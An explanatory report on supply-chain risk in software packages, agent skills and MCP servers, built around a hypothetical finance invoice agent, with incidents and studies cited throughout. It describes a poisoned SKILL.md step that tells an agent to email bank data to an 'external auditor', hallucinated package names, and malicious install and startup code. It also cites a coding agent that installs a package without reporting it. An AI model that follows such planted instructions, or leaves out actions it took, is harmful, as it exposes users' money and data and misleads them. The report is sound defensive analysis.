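# How Open-Source Packages and Agent Skills Move from Hobby Projects into Production, and the Supply-Chain Risks

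## What packages and agent skills are, and what runs when one is installed

A software package is a bundle of reusable code published under a name and version number for others to build on. Programmers install packages with a short command, such as `pip install` for Python or `npm install` for JavaScript. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, by reading files, running programs and calling other services. An agent skill, a newer kind of component, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Many packages and skills began as one person's side project. Some are now part of production workflows, the processes that an organisation relies on and that involve real money, real data or live systems, and whoever controls such a component could use it to gain access to the workflow.

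In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a finance department is tired of matching supplier invoices to bank payments by hand, so she spends a few evenings building an agent to do it. She installs a Python package that reads PDFs, copies in a skill that a stranger shared online, and connects the agent to the accounting system. A year later, the whole department uses it.

### Packages, registries and dependencies

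The PDF package comes from a registry, a public service that hosts packages and lets people download them by name. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm, which shares its name with the installation tool.

A dependency is a component that another piece of software needs. The PDF package is a direct dependency of the agent because the analyst asked for it. That package may need another one for handling fonts, which may need a third for compression. The font and compression packages are transitive dependencies, meaning they come in through another dependency without the analyst asking for them.

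Software usually states its needs as a range of versions. In the notation of pip's manual, `SomePackage==1.0.4` means exactly that version and `SomePackage>=1.0.4` means that version or any later one. npm's common form, `^1.0.4`, accepts anything from 1.0.4 up to but not including 2.0.0. Within the range, pip picks the latest version that fits, so the meaning of a range changes whenever somebody publishes a new release. But pip also leaves an already installed version alone unless the user asks for an upgrade. The analyst's laptop may therefore still hold the version from January, while the server that the IT department sets up in September, from the same list of packages, gets a release that came out that morning. Nobody edited the list. (A lockfile, a record of the exact versions and file hashes to install, prevents this where a project has one.)

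### From the command to running code

After someone types `pip install SomePackage`, roughly the following happens, going by the manual and pip's *Broad functionality overview*:

1. pip works out what the user asked for: a name with a version range, or else a local file, a folder or a web address.
2. It fetches the registry's page for that name, which lists the available files, and picks one.
3. It downloads the file and extracts the metadata, which names further dependencies. It then repeats the lookup for each of those, sometimes going back to choose a different file, until the list is complete.
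4. If the file is a source distribution, pip builds it. If it is a wheel, a ready-made archive, there is nothing to build.
5. pip puts the files where Python looks for packages, dependencies first.
6. Later, when a program imports the package, Python executes the package's opening code.

To build a source distribution in step 4, pip runs a program supplied by the package's author. Sometimes pip has to build a package just to learn what it depends on, so the author's code runs before pip has the full list of packages to install. pip's developers warn in *Secure installs* that a default install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". A user can tell pip to accept only wheels.

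It is harder to determine how often the build code runs in practice. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites Christopher Ariza, who reported at the PyTexas 2026 conference that 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still ship a `setup.py`, the older kind of build program. This count probably overstates the exposure, because a package can also offer a wheel, which pip normally installs instead of running the build program.

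The files a wheel unpacks can still run later, most obviously when a program imports the package. In April 2026 two malicious releases of lightning, a package for training AI models, started a hidden background task as soon as a program imported them. Python also reads certain configuration files, with names ending in `.pth`, every time it starts, and executes any line in them that begins with "import". A malicious release of litellm in March 2026 included such a file, so once it was installed, starting Python for any purpose sent the machine's cloud credentials to the attacker, even if nobody used litellm. A package can also run code at startup by installing a file named `sitecustomize.py`, which Python looks for each time it starts.

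From version 3.18, Python will ignore import lines in `.pth` files. However, according to Python's *site* documentation, version 3.15 introduces a replacement, the `.start` file, whose entries also run at every startup, even if no program uses the package. The new format is tidier and easier to inspect.

JavaScript's npm looks up packages, chooses versions and downloads them in much the same way, but its best-known risk has been the install script, code in a package that runs during installation, before anyone uses the package. Until recently, every dependency, direct or transitive, could run one by default. According to the blog post *npms defaults are bad* (2026), very few packages need to, and most of those that do are compiling code for the particular machine. The same post describes how an attacker used an install script in March 2026 against axios, a popular package for making web requests.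 The attacker published a clean version of a package named plain-crypto-js, published a malicious version eighteen hours later, and made it a dependency of a compromised axios release. Anyone who installed that release also received plain-crypto-js, whose install script planted a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine.

npm version 12 changed the default in July 2026. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced, npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. npm's documentation describes what a user now sees: the install skips the scripts and ends with a list of the packages it skipped. Approvals go into the project's `package.json` file and by default cover only the version that somebody reviewed. Two rival tools, pnpm and Bun, already worked this way.

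The new default did not reach everyone at once. Most people get npm with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Node.js 26.7.0 still came with npm 11.19.0 on 5 August 2026, according to du Hamel's *Node.js 26.7.0 (Current)* (2026). Running `npm --version` shows which default a machine uses. Even version 12 protects users only during installation. Importing a JavaScript package runs its top-level code, and no package manager can change that because it is how the language works, as NodeSource explains in *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?*

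### What an agent skill contains

Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A skill is a folder whose only required file is a text file named `SKILL.md`. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires that file to begin with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The author writes instructions below these fields in ordinary language, in any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

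A harmless skill for the analyst's agent could look like this:

```markdown
---
name: invoice-matching
description: Matches supplier invoices to bank payments. Use when the user asks which invoices are paid, unpaid or paid twice.
---
1. Ask for the folder of PDF invoices and the bank export.
2. Run scripts/extract.py on the folder. It prints supplier, number, date and amount.
3. Match each invoice to a payment by number and amount.
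4. For invoices in a foreign currency, read references/currencies.md first.
5. List whatever does not match, for a person to check. Never approve a payment.
```

The agent loads the skill in three stages because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When the agent starts, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the analyst then asks which of March's invoices are still open, the model compares her request with the descriptions, selects this skill, and reads the rest of `SKILL.md`, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. The agent opens the other files only when the instructions require them, so it never opens `currencies.md` if all the invoices are domestic.

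Agents handle scripts differently from documents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent runs a script, the source code never enters the model's context. The agent receives only the script's output, which for `extract.py` is the table it prints. If the script also copied the invoices to somebody else's server, the agent would see the same table.

The skill thus contains both code and instructions, and either can do harm alone. Suppose an attacker rewrites step 5 so that the agent also emails the bank export to an "external auditor". The folder contains no new code, so a scanner that looks for malicious programs would find nothing, and the model reads the altered step as it read the original. Li and colleagues contrast this with databases, where a well-written program sends the command and the user's data through separate channels, so the data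 can never become a command. A skill has no such separation. For the same reason, "Never approve a payment" is only an instruction to the model and does not block payments. An optional field, `allowed-tools`, names tools that the skill may use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this field, but the company's kit for building agents does not read it.

Skills are therefore harder to review than conventional tools, whose inputs and outputs follow a fixed schema. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classifies tools as verifiable before use and skills as only partly verifiable. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) recommends installing skills from trusted sources, and reading every bundled file before installing one from anywhere else.

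### What an MCP server adds

A skill can tell an agent how to reconcile invoices, but the agent still needs access to the accounting system. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to an outside tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard introduced in November 2024. Before the protocol, connecting AI applications to tools could take a separate integration for every pair, so five applications and eight tools could need forty integrations. With the protocol, each application and each tool needs to support the standard only once, which takes thirteen implementations.

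The server for the analyst's accounting system might offer two operations, one that lists open invoices and one that marks an invoice as paid, each with defined fields. These fields are more orderly than free text and keep instructions and data partly separate, but they don't make the server trustworthy. MCP servers are ordinary software with their own dependencies, and people typically install them straight from the author's code repository with no mandatory review. The sentence that the attacker slipped into `SKILL.md` also becomes far more dangerous when the agent has a server that lets it mark invoices as paid.

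### Whose permissions the code has

On an ordinary computer, a program has the rights of the account that started it, and a package becomes part of the program that imports it. The PDF package can therefore read whatever the analyst can read, including the payroll folder and the passwords saved on her laptop, and so can the compression package two levels down. When the department moves the agent to a server, the components get the rights of the service account there, which may include posting entries to the ledger.

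Skills mostly work the same way, but with more variation between products. Li and colleagues note that the same `SKILL.md` runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the local user's full rights under Claude Code, unless someone turns on its isolation modes. A skill that is safe enough on the API may therefore not be safe enough under Claude Code.

### Three ways a supply-chain attack begins

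A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a component the target chose to install, or through the service that delivered that component, rather than through a direct break-in. A defender's options depend a good deal on how the attack started.

Some components are created to do harm, and the attacker only has to get people or agents to choose them, for instance by using a name one letter away from a popular one. On skill marketplaces, the sites and indexes from which people and agents install skills, an attacker can also inflate download counts or word a description so that agents select the skill more often. In a variant called dependency confusion, which pip's manual warns about, the attacker publishes a package on the public registry under the same name as a company's private one. If pip is set to search both places, it may install the public copy. A component created to do harm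 can still have a clean first version, as plain-crypto-js did, and a review that day would have passed it.

In other attacks, somebody takes over a genuine component by stealing a publisher's account or hijacking the system that builds the releases. The compromised axios release is an example. Checking the name, author and project history does not help much, because all of them are real. Skills carry a further risk because the user approves the skill rather than a particular version of its text, so the approval still applies after someone changes the text.

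Other components contain a flaw that their developers introduced by mistake, and an attack begins only when an outsider exploits it. npm itself had such a flaw. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the Git program on the user's machine, and so run code even for users who had switched install scripts off. Flaws seem to be common in skills. Li and colleagues cite a scan published in January 2026 that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, though that figure does not separate careless authors from hostile ones.

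The remedies can conflict. Waiting a week before accepting a new release gives other people time to notice a takeover, but it also delays any fix for a known flaw by a week.

### The four parties

A maintainer is a person who can change a project's code or publish its releases. A side project often has only one, an unpaid volunteer who may not know that a finance department depends on the work. The registry or marketplace hosts the component and sets the rules for distributing it. Its defaults matter a great deal, and npm's install scripts were for years an example of this. The major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. The organisation that uses the component decides, or fails to decide, what to install and which accounts and data the component can reach.

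The fourth party is everyone whose money or data is at stake. In the invented case, these are the suppliers waiting to be paid, whose bank details are on the invoices the agent reads. They did not choose the PDF package and have no practical way to find out that it is there.

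## How side projects reach production without a decision

Most people inside the company know as little about the PDF package as the suppliers do. Components like this tend to come in as part of a smaller job, such as fixing a bug or saving a colleague some typing, so nobody ever has to decide whether the company should depend on them.

### A prototype that colleagues start to rely on

The analyst's invoice agent is a hypothetical example, but nothing in its history is unusual. It is a Python script that collects invoices from a mailbox, matches them to a bank export and drafts the payments. It uses four components written by strangers: the PDF package, the copied skill, the MCP server and a gateway library, which lets a program call language models from different companies in the same way. One such library is litellm, which had the malicious release in March 2026.

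| Date | What changed | What the components could reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The analyst runs the agent on her laptop and reads through the results herself | Her mailbox and files, and a read-only view of open invoices |
| 9 March | Two colleagues want it too, so she points it at the shared mailbox | Every supplier's invoices and bank details |
| 15 June | Marking invoices as paid is tedious, so an administrator gives her login that right | The ledger, including the power to change it |
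| 7 September | IT moves the agent to a server so that it runs while she is on holiday | A service account with all the necessary passwords, at all hours |
| 2 November | A coding agent adds a package for exchange rates | The same systems, now open to one more stranger's code |
| 7 December | The department stops matching by hand, and a manager approves the drafted payments in one batch | In effect, the company's outgoing payments |

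The only review took place in January, when the analyst spent half an hour reading the skill's instructions, running the agent on thirty old invoices and comparing its matches with her own. That was reasonable care for a script that printed a list for one person, but by December the whole department's payments depended on it.

Several people could have stopped to decide whether the side project should go into production, but they gave sensible answers to narrower questions. The administrator considered whether this colleague should be allowed to mark invoices as paid, and IT considered whether the server had room. Since everything was free, there was also no purchase order, which often prompts a company to look into a new supplier.

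It is hard to say how common this is, because no public record shows when colleagues begin to rely on a prototype. *Contractual Skills* (2026), a design framework for skills in companies, describes a similar drift. Informal text files may be enough for a team with a few skills, but they become company assets once many business lines use them, and their output can influence finance decisions. The framework proposes a remedy but does not measure how common the problem is.

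### A dependency of a dependency

When the analyst installed her PDF package, pip automatically installed the compression package two levels below it. She could in principle have decided whether to use that package, but she had no reason to know its name. The maintainers whose packages depend on it did choose it, but for their own projects, without considering her ledger.

In March 2016, many companies discovered at once that they depended on left-pad, a tiny npm package that added characters to the front of text to bring it to a given length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had also published a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. InfoQ (2016) reported that Koçulu withdrew all his packages when npm transferred the name to the company. Developers could no longer build or install thousands of projects, including Babel and React, which much of the web's JavaScript relied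 on. Many important packages had acquired left-pad through another package, line-numbers. npm's account also describes projects that depended on left-pad "directly or indirectly".

Kik's builds also failed. According to a company statement quoted in MetaFilter's *I've liberated my modules* (2016), this happened because Kik used JSCS, a tool for checking JavaScript code, which relied on left-pad through a long chain of other packages. So the company whose complaint started the dispute had been depending on Koçulu's work without knowing it. npm restored left-pad about two hours after it disappeared.

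In 2016 the code only went missing, but if one missing package can stop a company's build, a malicious release of that package can also get into the build. Skills have begun to form similar chains of dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports many skills that bring in packages only through other skills.

### A build tool that can publish

Many projects use an automated build system to test and publish releases. To publish, the system needs a key or permission to obtain one, and a tool that runs in the same job may be able to use that access too. A maintainer who adds a code formatter or security scanner could consider this risk, which is easy to miss because the tool has nothing to do with publishing and someone may have set up the key years earlier.

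SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, a security vendor's report, describes an August 2026 attack in which someone published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, a package with about 671,000 downloads a month. The attacker did not have to steal npm credentials, because anyone could start the project's release process by commenting "npm publish" on a proposed change. The process, which had permission to publish to npm under the project's name, then fetched the attacker's copy of the code and ran an install script from it.

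A new version of that package appeared that day under a name its users already trusted, and they made no new choice. The analyst is in the same position with her gateway library. She has never seen the tools that build it, but a flaw in one of them could reach her department's ledger.

### A skill copied from a public repository

Skills mostly spread by copying. A developer finds a skill's folder in a public repository (a project's files and their history) and copies it into another project. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 `SKILL.md` files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Of these, 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection.

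In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to skills after projects copy them. They matched 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a large skill marketplace, with 23,199 from ordinary GitHub projects by name and text similarity. In 70.3% of the 3,709 resulting pairs, the project's version matched the published one almost word for word. 53% of the reused skills never changed after adoption, and projects rarely adopted later changes to the original.

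A copy may be unchanged because someone read it carefully and found nothing to change. Later edits to the original don't reach the copy, which protects it from malicious changes but also means it misses fixes.

The analyst did choose her skill, but as a page of instructions to try out. It did not look like software, and copying the folder left no entry in her list of installed packages. She might also have assumed that other users had already looked at it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of listings on ClawHub, another skill marketplace, had neither a star nor a comment, which leaves little visible sign of scrutiny. Scrutiny matters because 85.06% of the skills the study could read contained text that pointed to powers such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. The study's detector matched words and patterns, so this figure counts mentions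 of such powers, not their use.

### A package that a coding agent chooses

A coding agent asked to build a login page may also install a password package. In an example from *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), the agent runs `pip3 install passlib` but doesn't mention it in its written reply. The user could object only after noticing a new line in the code or the command log. The paper is a plan for an experiment, so it has no figures yet on how often this happens.

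Estimates of how often coding agents add packages differ, but one from 2025 suggests that they rarely do. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, written by coding agents. The agents' code loaded a library in 29.5% of them, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the project. Three quarters of the new dependencies had a stated version.

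In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or roughly 24,000, were additions. Twist and Zhang started from the same collection of pull requests and counted 2,128 additions. The studies cover different sets of languages and extract dependencies differently, which may explain part of the gap, but neither rate deserves much confidence when the counts differ elevenfold.

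Singla and colleagues also found that 2.46% of the versions agents chose when adding or updating dependencies had flaws that were already public, compared with 1.64% of the versions people chose. A repaired version was available for about 87% of the agents' flawed choices. The agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. However, people and agents may have been working on different tasks, and a person who sets out to repair old dependencies will naturally fix more of them.

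Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, ran a newer test with controlled tasks. They gave two coding agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sixty programming jobs three times each, without mentioning any dependency. In runs where the agent declared the expected package, Opus chose something other than the latest release 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%.

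Most of the outdated choices came from one place. For GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, both agents wrote version labels from memory in all thirty runs, for example version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Leaving those runs out brings the rates down to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. For PyPI and npm the rate was zero, mostly because the agents used install commands that fetch the newest release. (DeepSeek also had an odd moment with a database connector, when it saw the latest version and picked a much older one "for predictability".)

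Old releases may contain known flaws, so Sharma and colleagues treat the latest one as the right answer. But the latest release is also the one the fewest people have examined, and an agent that always installs it would have installed the malicious axios release. The invoice agent probably uses whatever version of the exchange-rate package was newest on the morning of 2 November.

### Package names that models invent

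A language model can also recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one and wait for somebody to install it. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the problem in 2023. The name "slopsquatting" dates from a conversation between two people in April 2025. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), written by one of them, credits the word to the other, Seth Larson.

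The best-known measurement is in *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Some tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of widely used packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the code and also asked each model which packages were needed. They then compared these names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

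Of the 2.23 million packages that models recommended, 19.7% did not exist, and these had 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The recurring names are the useful ones for an attacker, who can find them by asking the same questions a victim might ask.

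Those models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, date from 2023 and early 2024, so the 19.7% figure is out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the highest rates have disappeared. The lowest rate has barely changed from the 3.59% that GPT-4 Turbo achieved in the earlier study.

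All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules prevent outsiders from taking some of these names. Churilov puts the model fees for a search on this scale at about $1,160, and registering a package costs nothing.

Attackers do not seem to be rushing to register the invented names. Of 2,282 such names, somebody registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty placeholders, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public during that time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. Only a large effect would have been detectable in a sample this small. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

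Churilov tested the models without tools. A coding agent that runs `pip install` on an invented name gets an error and can correct itself, so agents may well do better than these rates suggest. But the error disappears once an attacker has registered the name, so checking that a package exists is not enough. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the suspect names from small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of known projects.

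Invented package names can also spread through skills. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traces one such name, `react-codeshift`, to a set of 47 AI-written skills added to a public repository in October 2025. Two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift`, which appears to blend the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, the name had spread to 237 repositories, mostly through direct copies and once through a Japanese translation.

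Eriksen registered the package himself and left it empty. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, it was downloaded one to four times a day for the rest of the week. He attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill, which is plausible, but five days of download counts aren't enough to tell an agent from a curious person or a slow scanner. No harm resulted, but at least 237 copies of the instruction had spread before anyone, malicious or not, appears to have checked whether the package was real.

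### How many skills there are, and how many are in use

Public skills have multiplied quickly. *Agent Skills* (2026), a data analysis, counted 40,285 on skills.sh in early February 2026. Jia and colleagues report a ninefold rise in three months, to 1,434,046. That is the number they could download from SkillsMP, a marketplace that automatically gathers skill files from GitHub and listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June. *SkillsBench* (2026) combined several sources and counted about two million, with a peak of 33,692 new skills on 7 April.

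These totals depend heavily on what counts as a skill. Only 0.52% of the records that Jia and colleagues downloaded were identical, compared with half the files in GitSkills, so SkillsMP probably leaves out most copies. GitSkills contains about 1.88 million distinct texts. One contributor accounts for 17,284 of the roughly 138,000 skill files studied in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), and at least 14.4% of the files carry a mark showing that AI generated them. Growth has also slowed on at least one site, ClawHub. Its listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, but Xiong and Zhang found that the number of new skills created peaked in March and had dropped to a fraction of that by May.

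All of this measures supply. Files take little effort to produce, and Xiong and Zhang treat even download counts as a measure of attention rather than active use. The counts from working projects are much smaller. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 601 skills in 158 repositories, with a median of two per repository.

There is even less evidence about how widely companies use skills. *@skills* (2026) lists official skill collections from large firms, with 138 skills from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, 92 from Google and six from the payments company Stripe. It concludes that skills are becoming a primary way for such providers to reach agents. The list shows that these firms want customers to use their skills, but not how many customers do. In finance, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) tested skills on investment-management tasks, which suggests that researchers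 are interested. A finance department like the analyst's would probably keep its skills in a private repository, and the GitHub counts cover only public ones. Skills may now be common in finance departments, but these figures are not evidence of that.

### The case for reusing code anyway

The analyst would have been unwise to write everything herself. A PDF reader takes far longer than a few evenings to write, and hers would have failed on some supplier's unusual invoice that the public package has handled for years. Twist and Zhang make the usual argument that reuse makes developers more productive and saves them from rebuilding well-tested functions.

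For some kinds of code, the argument for using an established package instead of writing your own is close to decisive. Singla and colleagues propose a test in which a coding agent must verify the digital signature on an incoming message. They would pass an agent that uses an approved cryptography package and score a homemade version as unsafe. But wide use is better at exposing honest mistakes than at stopping theft. The axios package was popular and well tested, but that did not protect anyone who installed the release an attacker had published.

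Developers have less reason to install small packages now that coding agents can write the same code. left-pad once saved a programmer a few minutes, but an agent can write its function in seconds. Tests by Sharma and colleagues give some idea of how far this might go. Although their npm tasks were based on the registry's ten most-downloaded packages, Opus 5.5 finished 21 of its 30 npm runs without declaring any dependency. Across all six ecosystems, it did so in 34 of 180 runs. The researchers set those runs aside because they were studying version choices, so the quality of the replacement code is unknown.

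Someone also has to be responsible for code that an agent writes. When a public package has a bug, another user may report it and a maintainer, often unpaid, may fix it. If the analyst's agent had written its own exchange-rate function, she would have had to find any mistakes herself. That would have been worthwhile for code that looks up a rate and multiplies by it, but not for code that reads PDFs.

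## Listing everything a workflow depends on

The analyst could name the four components of her invoice agent that she chose herself, but perhaps not the exchange-rate package, and certainly not the compression package. When a component turns out to be dangerous, the company will first need to know whether it has that component.

### Why companies could not find Log4j

In December 2021, news broke of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free package that Java programs use to record their activity. The flaw, often called Log4Shell, was easy to exploit and could give an attacker broad control of a machine. The volunteers behind Log4j soon published a fix, but companies had to find out which of their systems contained Log4j before they could apply it. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and many companies had it only inside products they had bought.

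The US government Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that nobody had a "customer list" for Log4j, not even its developers. Ordinary scans often missed it because it sat deep inside other components, and many companies had to wait for their suppliers to tell them which products contained it. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, roughly sixteen years of work for one person. By July 2022 the board had not learned of any significant attack through Log4j, although few victims had any duty to report one. Most of the documented burden was therefore the work of finding and repairing affected software.

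The organisations that coped best with the Log4j vulnerability already knew where they used the library. The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted groups representing organisations that used SBOMs (software bills of materials), which are machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software. None reported having found Log4j by using one, though in theory the lists should have made it possible. The board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation for reading the lists.

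### What an SBOM contains

The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, record much the same things. In CycloneDX, the entry for the analyst's compression package might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "example-compression",
  "version": "1.8.2",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-compression@1.8.2",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }]
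}
```

The `purl` line gives the registry, name and version in a standard form, so a program can look the package up in a database of known flaws. The hash is calculated from the package's file and changes if anyone alters the file. Another part of the SBOM records that the font package needs this one, which explains why this one is included.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in more than a dozen other countries, sets out 17 fields. Eight describe each component, and nine describe the SBOM itself, such as which tool produced it and whether it was produced before or after the build. The SBOM should include transitive dependencies at every depth, and its author should write "unknown" for missing information rather than leave a gap.

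The guidance also lets authors leave out files that are not code. This makes sense for icons and manuals, but it could also exclude `SKILL.md`, which is plain text but directs what the agent does.

### Manifests, lockfiles and the machine itself

The easiest place to start is the manifest, the file where a developer lists what a project needs, such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for JavaScript. It names only direct dependencies, so the analyst's manifest would list the exchange-rate package but not the compression package. It also often gives a range of versions or no version. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found no explicit version for 74.4% of the dependencies it detected.

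A lockfile lists both, with exact versions. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two popular SBOM tools, Syft and Trivy, on lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. Both tools reproduced every dependency in every file. The researchers checked the output against those same lockfiles, so the result indicates that the tools copy a lockfile accurately, but it could not show whether a server actually runs what its lockfile lists.

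Installing with pip does not create a lockfile by default, so a project like the analyst's may not have one. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate lockfiles automatically for 220 Python projects that lacked them and succeeded with only 42. They used only Poetry, which is incompatible with many projects' build settings, and recommend uv or pip-tools for the rest.

SBOM tools vary widely in how many of a JavaScript project's packages they list. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three tools on 2,050 popular projects with fresh lockfiles. On average, cdxgen listed 98.72% of the packages, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Syft and Trivy listed fewer mainly because they tend to leave out development dependencies, which are needed to build and test a program but not to run it. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages.

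Leaving those out is reasonable in a list of what runs on the server, but a bad choice for anyone who wants to know whether an attacker's code ran on a developer's laptop or in the build system. The difference will affect more companies from December 2027, when EU law will require manufacturers to supply SBOMs.

When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. Readers can easily mistake an empty list for good news, so comparing the number of entries with the number of installed packages is a useful check before relying on an SBOM. Wrong versions are harder to notice. For Python projects, *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that GitHub's own SBOM tool gave the right version for only 21.6% of the components it had correctly identified.

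Scanning the running machine avoids some of these problems. `pip list` prints every Python package in the current environment with its version, and `npm ls --all` does much the same for a JavaScript project. On the department's server, `pip list` would show the compression package, along with any packages an administrator had installed by hand. But each scan covers only one environment at one moment, so the analyst's laptop needs its own.

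Some code stays hidden even then. The PDF package could include a compiled image library, written in C, that appears in no manifest, lockfile or list of installed packages. Larson (2025) calls such components "phantom dependencies". He also wrote PEP 770, a standard that lets a Python package carry an SBOM of the software bundled inside it. According to the text of the standard, packages previously had no way to declare that software. The standard helps only if the maintainer supplies the SBOM.

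Comparing even an accurate inventory with a database of known flaws produces false alarms. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 warnings in 16 projects by hand and confirmed nine. Most of the false alarms concerned faulty code that the projects never used. A malicious release, however, can do damage even if the project never uses it.

### Recording skills and outside services

None of these methods would find the analyst's skill, because she copied the folder by hand. Somebody has to look through the folders where each agent keeps its skills and record the repository, path, and version each skill came from. The path is necessary because one repository can hold hundreds of skills. The record also needs a hash of each skill's whole folder, including scripts, so the department can later tell whether anyone has edited the skill.

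In April 2026, GitHub introduced `gh skill install`, which automates part of this listing (GitHub, 2026). It installs a skill and writes the repository, the version and a hash of the source folder into the top of `SKILL.md`, so the record stays with the skill when people copy it. A second command, `gh skill update`, searches the skill folders of the agents it supports and checks for changes to the originals. According to GitHub's *gh skill install* manual, if the user doesn't name a version, the install command takes the latest tagged release, or the current contents of the default branch if there is no release.

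The command, launched as a preview, does not solve the analyst's problem, because a skill she copied by hand has no such record. Anyone who can edit `SKILL.md` can also edit the record inside it, so the department should keep its own hash somewhere else. If nobody can trace the original, the entry should read "source unknown". CISA treats copied code as effectively a dependency and recommends tracking it as one, which seems right for copied skills too.

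Outside services also belong in the inventory. For the invoice agent, these include the accounting system, the company that runs the language model, and the mail provider. The department has no files to hash for these services, and their operators can change them several times a day. CISA acknowledges that such frequent changes make SBOMs hard to apply to cloud software. The department can at least record each service's address and operator, the account the agent uses, and the data it sends.

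An agent's inventory should show connections as well as components. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes recording which agents can call which tools, what those tools can reach, and which safeguards protect high-impact actions. Without these details, the department's list could include an MCP server and an accounting system but not show that the server can mark invoices as paid.

### Finding dependencies in a skill's instructions

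Skills have their own dependencies, but authors have no standard place to list them. They often mention these dependencies only in passing, in instructions such as "install the exchange-rate package first" or "then follow the bank-export skill". *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia and colleagues) describes SkillDepAnalyzer, a tool that recovers these dependencies from a skill's text.

The tool separates the structured fields at the top of a skill from the instructions below, collects anything that might be a dependency, and checks the context in which each candidate appears. An install command such as `npm install axios` counts immediately. A package name in an ordinary sentence counts only if the registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. Otherwise the tool keeps the name as a note, so that packages mentioned only in examples or troubleshooting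 tips aren't listed as dependencies.

The tool identifies other skills by comparing their repositories and paths as well as their names. It records MCP servers and other outside services separately. It then repeats the process for every skill it has found and looks up the dependencies of every package, skipping skills it has already visited to avoid an endless loop. It can export the result to SPDX or CycloneDX.

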